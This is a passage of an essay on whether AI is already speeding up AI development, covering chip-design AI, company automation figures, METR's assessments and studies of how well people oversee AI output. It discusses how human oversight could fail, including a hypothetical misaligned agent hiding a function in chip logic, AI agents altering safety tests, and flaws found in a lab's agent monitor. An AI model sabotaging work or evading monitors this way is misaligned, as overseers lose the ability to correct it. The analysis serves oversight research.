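In 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that AI could do part of the placement step. Their system, later named AlphaChip, places a chip's large blocks, such as its memories, on an empty layout one at a time. It then gets a score based on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. By practising on earlier designs, it learns placements that tend to score well. The team reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

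Other researchers disputed the result. A group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method and found in 2023 that older algorithms and commercial software often did as well or better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, criticised the *Nature* paper for leaving out data and code needed to check it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had not trained the system on earlier chip designs first and had used far less computing power. The first objection is serious because learning from earlier chips was the main point of the method.

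Google has since used AlphaChip on three generations of its AI processors, called TPUs. It reported that the system placed 10 blocks in the first, 15 in the second and 25 in the third, with wires 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts. This is good evidence that Google's engineers find AlphaChip useful, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the designs are secret. The dispute also concerns which software places blocks best, so software would still do most of the placement even if the critics were completely right.

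AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on several parts of the loop. It uses Google's Gemini language models to write many variations on a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best. Google reported three uses inside the company:

| Task | What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Running data centres | The rule for assigning jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power on average |
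| Chip design | Removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a coming TPU | Engineers accepted the change |
| Training Gemini | How the training software divides up large multiplications | That operation ran 23% faster, and training took 1% less time |

The circuit change is less impressive than it sounds because, according to Google's paper, ordinary synthesis software independently found the same saving. The training result is the clearest loop, since Gemini models helped to speed up the training of Gemini models. But the gain was small. A 23% speedup in one part of the work shortened training by 1%, so a 100-day run would end one day early. By Amdahl's law, that part made up only about a twentieth of the work. Each of these changes looks like one of Yudkowsky's bonds, and whether they amount to more depends on how many more such changes AI can find.

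Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or produces more chips by automating the factories and even the mines that supply them. AlphaEvolve contributes to the first loop and slightly to the second. Neither AlphaEvolve nor AlphaChip builds factories, so a company that designed its chips entirely with AI would still need many people to make them.

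AI systems have also designed whole processors, though simple ones. In 2023 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that AI had produced a working processor design in five hours, learning what the circuit should do from examples of inputs and outputs. The finished chip ran the Linux operating system at about the speed of an Intel 486, the Pentium's predecessor. In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that an AI agent had gone from a 219-word list of requirements to a complete processor layout in 12 hours. The layout was for an academic model of a manufacturing process, so no factory could make the chip without changes. People had written the requirements and the design software it used, but the agent carried out most of the steps from logic description to final checks without an engineer involved in each one.

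Models designed for other purposes can also contribute. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaDev found faster ways to sort data, which programmers now use in ordinary software. The magazine adds that AI still relied on people to set goals, design experiments and decide what counted as progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". That description fits the chip record well up to then, though AI has since come to write a much larger share of the code at AI companies.

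### Why this loop did not explode

Ramez Naam, a software engineer and science fiction writer, thinks the record counts against an intelligence explosion. In a 2010 passage that Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, Naam describes Intel as a self-improving superintelligence made of people and computers. Intel's engineers use computers with Intel chips, and better chips let them run better software for designing the next ones. Yet the company's growth slowed as it got larger. In his later essay *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam adds that the time chips take to double in power stayed roughly constant, although tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores were working on the next generation.

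He suggests that each improvement may be harder than the last. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then build one 41% more intelligent than itself (√2 ≈ 1.41). That AI could improve on itself by 19%, the next by 9%, and so on. Since √2 × ⁴√2 × ⁸√2 × … approaches 2, all later generations together would only double the first AI's intelligence. Princeton CITP, the blog of the university's technology policy centre, makes a similar point using chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. If the same is true of designing machines, intelligence might grow only slightly faster than linearly.

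Nobody knows whether designing AI is like this. Naam's example of a hard problem was protein folding, on which trillions of times more computing power had brought only limited progress. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved one part of it, predicting a protein's shape, by learning from known proteins instead of simulating every atom. Better methods can make a hard problem much easier. Naam also expected little work on human-like AI because he thought companies had no reason to pay for it, and he was clearly wrong.

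Yudkowsky doubts that Intel's chips did much to speed up the design of their successors. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he proposes a test that asks how much the engineers' progress would change if their computers lost the last ten years of improvements or came from ten years in the future. If doubling normally took 18 months, he guessed in 2008, it would take about 19 months with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones. He reasoned that the engineers' own thinking set the pace, and faster chips did not make them think faster. A commenter objected that the latest chips were too complicated to simulate on 1998 computers, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel could connect many old machines together. He acknowledged that he had no figures from Intel.

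Later research supports his view that human work mattered most. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that, even with better computers, keeping up the usual rate of doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. However, if AI could do the researchers' work, the number and speed of AI researchers would rise with the supply of chips, and the loop would be much stronger than Intel's.

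Vinding, a philosopher, replies that even with a million times as many agents writing software, chip factories and energy would soon limit progress, so an intelligence explosion would require something like an explosion of the whole economy. He accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply before, but thinks recent trends make another such change less likely. His argument is a good reason to expect delays, but it leaves open how capable AI could become on existing chips and power stations.

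The record therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Naam and Vinding make, which is that an improvement loop can run for decades without exploding while people do the thinking. Even this loop transformed the world. The number of transistors in a processor rose about 90 million-fold from the Intel 4004 to Blackwell, doubling about every two years.

Steady growth can also be enough to threaten human control. Hertling (*The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, 2014) agrees with Naam that AI will not improve itself overnight. He calculates that an AI would take 1.4 years to try a thousand ideas for improvement if it needed 12 hours to train and test each one. But if computing power doubled every 18 months, an AI that first needed 10,000 computers would need 100 after ten years and only one after twenty. There could then be a vast population of fast AI systems with motives unlike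 ours, and Hertling thinks humans would probably no longer control the future. Karnofsky makes a similar argument from numbers.

### Depending on computers to build computers

Tim Tyler, a programmer who argued with Yudkowsky about Intel, draws a different conclusion from the same history. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, he writes that nobody could design a modern processor without computers or build one without sophisticated machines. He thinks people and machines already form a self-improving system in which machines gradually replace the human part. He expects programmers to keep reviewing the machines' code for a while, then less often as they grow more confident in it.

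Tyler is clearly right that chip designers depend on computers. His claim is compatible with Yudkowsky's guess that ten years of better computers would hardly change Intel's pace. Slightly worse computers might delay engineers by a month, but without any computers they could not design a Pentium, let alone a Blackwell. This near-total dependence developed without an intelligence explosion.

Tyler's forecast about reviews is more worrying than he makes it sound. People usually trust a machine because they haven't found mistakes in it, but the Pentium had been on sale for a year before Nicely noticed anything wrong. If people review less because they have found no mistakes, they become less likely to find any that exist.

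Still, people remain in control of the design software they depend on. Engineers can change a program's targets, reject its layouts or buy a competitor's product. Governments can even use this dependence to control other people. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and it lifted the restrictions in July. The companies that owned the software could withhold it without interference from the programs.

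The programs used to design computers have had no goals of their own. A wiring program shortens wires because its programmers wrote it to do so, and it has no plans for the finished chip. It can make a disastrous mistake, but it will not hide the mistake to avoid correction. Seventy years of safe dependence on design software is therefore weak evidence that depending on AI will be safe.

General-purpose AI agents may be different, because they plan, use other software and may be misaligned. If such an agent wrote a chip's logic description, it could add a hidden function, and no person could find it by inspecting the finished layout. Chip companies would have to rely on their old method of having one program check another's work. That would protect them only if the checker did not share the agent's aims, and they could not assume this if the same AI model did both jobs.

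## Measurements of how far AI now builds AI

In 2022 the researcher Thomas Woodside published a list of cases in which AI was already speeding up AI progress, such as Google's AlphaChip and an assistant that suggested code to programmers. He argued that recursive self-improvement had already begun, so people were wrong to prepare for it only as a future event. All his examples still needed people to make them work, and he thought human slowness was preventing an explosion in AI progress. He expected people to become less and less involved in AI development.

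Readers disagreed about what the examples meant. One argued that small gains without an explosion count slightly against a sudden takeoff, because they are more likely if progress is gradual. If this outcome had a 90% chance under the gradual theory and a 60% chance under the sudden one, someone who started with even odds should move to 60–40 in favour of gradual progress. Another replied that nobody had predicted an explosion from such minor help, so the evidence was very weak. By 2026 the help was no longer minor, and companies had begun to measure it.

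### What the companies counted

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the company's model, Claude, was producing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase (Fortune, 2026). It also reports that the amount of code each engineer merged stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

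Anthropic gave higher figures in a securities filing in October, which Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If Anthropic counted code the same way both times, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. The amount of code is a poor guide to the pace of research, since nobody suggests that Anthropic's research became five times faster in those three months.

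In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Fortune explains that Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Scribner adds that AI collaborated on 90% of the work. Anthropic's own models rated who led each piece of work, so the 26% estimate will be wrong if they misjudged Claude's part.

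If the 26% of work that Claude led had once taken 26% of the time, having Claude finish it instantly would make research only about 1.35 times faster (1 ÷ 0.74), assuming people did everything else at their old speed. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

Less is known about OpenAI. Scribner reports that, according to an employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models. The employee says that people direct the experiments, while AI systems run them and correct much of the work. OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks. Both sources are weaker evidence than a measurement, but they describe the same division of labour as Anthropic's figures, in which people set the task and AI does most of it.

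### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Companies' figures about themselves are hard to check. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence from after the model's release.

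Surveys about AI and productivity can be badly wrong. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that does not make people better at judging their own speed.

Anthropic later gave METR much more access. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not try the unreleased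 models itself or ask to.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on this index since October 2025 with how fast they improved before then.

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
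| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. The index covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on many of its tests.

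METR had data on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could still argue that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to maintain. Outsiders who wait for each release see such evidence late, which is a reason to value inside access.

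METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR calls its judgment substantially uncertain.

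The public can't check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since a good account of what makes training faster would help a rival. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers are also unsure how to combine it.

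METR was also less independent than an auditor with legal powers would be. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it might lose access to companies in future by criticising the redactions.

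*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared. Evidence of fast progress might please investors, but the company also had a reason to prefer a low estimate, because its safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a warning sign. It is therefore hard to guess which way its interests would have biased the evidence.

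Even taken at face value, METR's assessment does not describe a closed loop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

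### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training and how well the training methods use it. Growth in computing power has not sped up, so the methods must have improved more than twice as fast. If methods used to supply half of all growth, they would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double.
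2. Researchers need both working time and computing power to find better methods. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour each month.

Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, and the third step raises this to perhaps ten. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in one another's way.

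Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match. The match is weak confirmation, because people judge their own productivity badly and the square root is an assumption. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, for example, tripling the rate of progress in methods would take only about five times as much labour.

Kwa, a METR researcher with whom some colleagues disagree, starts instead from the eightfold rise in code. Suppose engineers once spent half their time coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning. Even instant coding could then only double their code output, because the other work would take all their time. An eightfold rise suggests that other work does not limit them so strictly. But a reader replied that easier coding may only let a team test more ideas while it finds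 good ones about as often as before. In that case, code output could rise eightfold with hardly any gain in discoveries.

Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion about full recursive self-improvement. These forecasts assume that each round of faster research will keep speeding up the next. One year of data can show that the pace has roughly doubled, but it is much weaker evidence that the pace will double again. Generation time could still reach a minimum, as Ord expects.

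### What people still do

People at these companies still choose the goals, divide up the computing power, judge the results and approve releases. According to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Favaro and Clark think AI still struggles most with alignment and "research taste", the sense of which questions are worth pursuing.

No company has published a test of whether it could still do each task without AI, so the last column below is a judgment based on how the work seems to be divided.

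| Task | Who does it now | Could the company do it without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | People, probably with advice from AI | Yes |
| Dividing up computing power | People | Yes, though they may use AI to predict what each project needs |
| Writing code | Mostly AI | Yes, but far more slowly |
| Running experiments | Mostly AI for experimental models at OpenAI | Yes, but it could run fewer |
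| Reviewing code | People, with help from AI | Not at the current volume |
| Judging results | People, often using tests and analysis that AI helped to produce | Yes for small experiments, but doubtful for the largest |
| Approving releases | People | Anyone can sign, but preparing the evidence would take much longer |

The problem is clearest in code review. If a colleague needed 20 minutes in 2024 to check the code an engineer produced in a day, checking eight times as much code with equal care would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, and checking 45 times as much would take 15 hours. Some of the extra code may be simple or repetitive, and so quicker to check. But people probably don't read all of it as carefully as they did in 2024, and AI presumably does part of the reviewing.

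There is little public evidence on how closely people review AI-written work. Anthropic now measures how well its staff can oversee AI agents and intervene in what they do, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents, which were already doing real work. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

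To measure how much AI helps programmers, METR needed some of them to do tasks without it. Many refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, according to a METR statement reproduced in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

The programmers who refuse to work without AI could presumably still write code by hand. But a company that stopped using AI might lose staff and work more slowly, and after a few years its newer engineers might, like the lender's replacement loan officers, never have done the job unaided.

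### Whether any of this is self-improvement

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, and doubts that better test scores show progress towards a closed loop. A company can train a model on tasks with answers that software can check, such as mathematics and programming. The model tries many answers, and training reinforces whatever led to the right ones. This works well for code, but a model that gets better at programming does not necessarily get better at deciding which experiment to run.

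Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 that gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did not see the papers, and the researchers who wrote them graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software they needed but failed badly at the research. They made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

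He also expects a loop without outside direction to run out of new ideas. Many copies of one model tend to make similar choices, so adding copies may not add variety. He compares the result to the howl of a microphone placed too near its speaker.

This is a strong case against the claim that AI can already run its own research, and it fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions alone. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate of the pace, because people can supply the judgment that the agents lack. A researcher who picks one good question and hands the rest to AI may work much faster, even if the AI could never have picked the question. For loss of control, this combination of human judgment and AI work matters more than whether the system has a "self".

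In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis argues that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good's essay. He says that experiments in self-improvement produce modest gains for a cycle or two and then level off, and that human researchers conceived every major advance between 2023 and 2025. He quotes a review in which McKenzie and colleagues conclude that everything that matters in training is "controlled by humans at every stage".

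His paper is dated 30 November 2025, and later evidence bears on its claims in different ways:

| Claim in the paper | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AI system has improved itself for long without people | Still true as far as public evidence shows |
| There is no sign of AI speeding up AI progress | Probably overtaken by METR's assessment |
| Progress comes entirely from people spending more on computing power and data | Overtaken, at least for the recent acceleration at Anthropic |
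| People control every stage | True of authority, but doubtful if it means that people understand and direct the work |

El Louadi had little chance to account for the faster growth, which METR dates from October 2025, a month before he finished writing. Some of the evidence also came from models that outsiders could not see. But his argument from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, was already weak. He notes that yearly gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. Leading models were scoring around 90 out of 100 by then, so the gains had to shrink however much the models were improving.

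People at Anthropic still decide what Claude works on and can overrule it. But once Claude leads a quarter of the research and writes nearly all the code, the right to overrule it protects people only if they notice when they should use it.

### Where to draw the line

Companies have tried to decide in advance how much AI-driven progress calls for stronger safeguards. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets two conditions. First, the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, automation is plausibly responsible, rather than more computing power or some other input.

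The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels. A model reached the first if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reached the second if it could fully automate AI research, or if, for several months, it helped produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Steady progress at twice the old rate would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's second level.

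A numerical threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a company crosses it. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. According to Brinsa, a private version that METR read gave a central estimate slightly below a twofold speedup and said the true figure might be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

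METR, a nonprofit, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, while Cotra thinks the evidence shows that it already has. The data cannot settle this, because the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A safer policy would specify who decides in such cases and apply the safeguards while the answer is in doubt.

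Jackson, at the Institute for Security and Technology, asks which configurations of AI development call for stronger safeguards. Suppose two companies both double their pace, but one lets AI agents change the tests used to decide whether a new model is safe, while the other keeps those tests under a separate human team. The first is clearly more dangerous, and a rule about configurations could treat it differently, but a threshold based on speed could not.

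Another option is to limit capability, whether people or AI produced it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures how badly a newly trained model predicts text. Researchers often convert it to perplexity, which is 10 if the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely words.

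In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal on Anthropic's behalf and publishes the company's loss curve, but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not depend on the second stage of training, which teaches a model skills such as programming. A company could therefore make a model much better at AI research without changing its loss.

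Each type of rule would catch some cases and miss others:

| Case | Closed loop | Pace of progress | Capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the research, people choose the goals, and progress doubles | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it once models pass the limit |
| A person signs off each new model without understanding it | Misses it | Catches it only if progress is fast enough | Catches it once models pass the limit |
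| People build a model that can break into almost any network | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the limit measures that ability |
| A small laboratory closes the loop with weak models | Catches it | Catches it only if progress speeds up | Misses it |

A rule triggered only by a closed loop therefore misses the three cases that best match the arguments that humans could lose control without one. Companies could also easily avoid the rule by keeping one person in the process to approve whatever the machines produce. METR made a related criticism in May, saying that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

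The rule would also take effect late. Companies are likely to automate the last human tasks only after people have spent months or years doing less and less of the other work. By the time a loop closed, the staff deciding whether to stop it might no longer know how to do the research themselves.

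## Studies of people who supervise or rely on machines

Researchers can measure how often people notice a machine's mistakes by showing them output with known faults and counting the corrections. Most of these experiments come from medicine and programming, where somebody knows the right answer. The results range from near-total failure to clear success, sometimes on the same kind of task.

### Reading mammograms with a machine

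In an experiment on automation bias, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) looked while seeing suggestions from a simulated AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. Every radiologist saw both kinds of suggestion, so the experiment compared each radiologist's own results under the two conditions rather than the results of randomly assigned groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats simulated readings like these as a warning sign that needs confirming.

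These figures do not show how well the radiologists would have done without advice, but a smaller experiment on brain scans includes that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI flagged an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal on their own but only 23% with the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. This is weak evidence that experience protects people from wrong AI advice, because there were only 30 readings at each level of experience, but the mammography experiment also suggests that it does.

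The best evidence on the other side comes from the Swedish MASAI trial (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted the scans by risk and gave the radiologists advice. One radiologist read the scans at low or intermediate risk, and two read those at high risk.

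| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI therefore found more cancers without more false alarms, and had 44% less reading to do. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, and Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. The trial is still much stronger evidence than the automation bias experiment because it was randomised, very large and part of a real screening programme.

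The two results are compatible. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time when the AI's advice is good and 20% of the time when it is bad. If 95% of the advice is good, she will be right 77% of the time overall. If she would have scored 70% alone, she is better off with the AI, even though she almost never corrects it. MASAI shows that radiologists can do better with AI than without it, but it is much weaker evidence about how often they caught the AI's mistakes.

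The ScreenTrustCAD trial comes closer to isolating what the person adds, since radiologists and AI read the same scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2% fewer. The radiologist seems to have helped, though both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

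### When a person improves on the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so most of these experiments had a human in the loop in the strict sense.

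The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One group of researchers had used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
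| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. A little algebra shows why that matters. Let *a* be the share of answers the AI gets right, *f* the share of its mistakes that the reviewer fixes, and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils by overruling them. Then:

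accuracy of the pair = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

The reviewer improves on the AI only if *f*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of answers the AI gets right, *f* is the share of its wrong answers she fixes, and *s* is the share of its right answers she spoils. She has to be more than 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one when the AI is right 73% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely when it is right 99% of the time. If she fixed half the mistakes of the 99% accurate AI, she would still lower its accuracy by spoiling more than about one right answer in 200. As AI improves, reviewers will find it harder to raise its accuracy, and companies will find it easier to argue for removing them.

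But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, and supervision is often there to prevent a few very bad ones. A reviewer who introduces ten harmless mistakes and prevents one disaster lowers average accuracy but may be well worth employing. These averages don't measure how well people handle rare, catastrophic errors, or whether they could stop a system that was doing harm.

The pattern holds for newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the minority of comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI again fell short of whichever did better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Sánchez describes an extreme example, a randomised trial in which doctors working through written cases scored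 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, but this finding comes from an exploratory comparison between studies, so other differences between the studies may explain it. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*. Its three authors checked 30 papers at each stage and acknowledge that they may have missed errors the agents made.

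### Reviewing an agent's work

Supervising an AI agent differs from checking a scan because the reviewer sees a finished piece of work, often with signs that it succeeded. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who could program in Python to each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was right in two tasks, wrong in two where it failed an automatic check, and wrong in two where it passed. Participants had been told that the check covered only basic functions. The order of the three kinds of task varied from person to person.

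People readily saw that something was wrong when the check failed, but when it passed, they fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults the check missed and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

At the imaginary company with a 30-day review, each system had a 5% chance of a serious hidden fault. If its reviewer had a detection rate like this, noticing 39% of faults, and could block 90% of those she noticed, the chance that at least one got through in ten generations would be 28%, compared with 40% if she noticed none. The real figure could be worse, because a short Python function is far easier to check than a new AI model. On the other hand, the participants spent minutes on each task, and a company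 could give several experts a month.

People may also relax quickly after seeing a failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. Dissanayake and colleagues found that this gap was unlikely to be chance, but it is based on few people, and visible failures made no difference to detection overall.

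Showing people more of what the agent did may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people in each, of an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out with the agent what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The same could happen to the lender's loan officers, who read one AI's summary of another's reasoning.

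Everyone in these experiments knew that researchers were watching, and people may check less at work. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treat passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct, an assumption that failed in the Python tasks. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to popular software projects. About 13,000 had a recorded review, and AI agents were the only reviewers in 59% of those cases. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that no person checked is unknown.

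AI reviewers are a decent substitute for human reviewers for some purposes. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer caught 80% of the bugs that people had found before accepting a change, and 64% of those that people found only afterwards. But the test included only bugs that a person had eventually found, so it cannot measure how well AI catches bugs that people never find.

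### Skills that fade or never form

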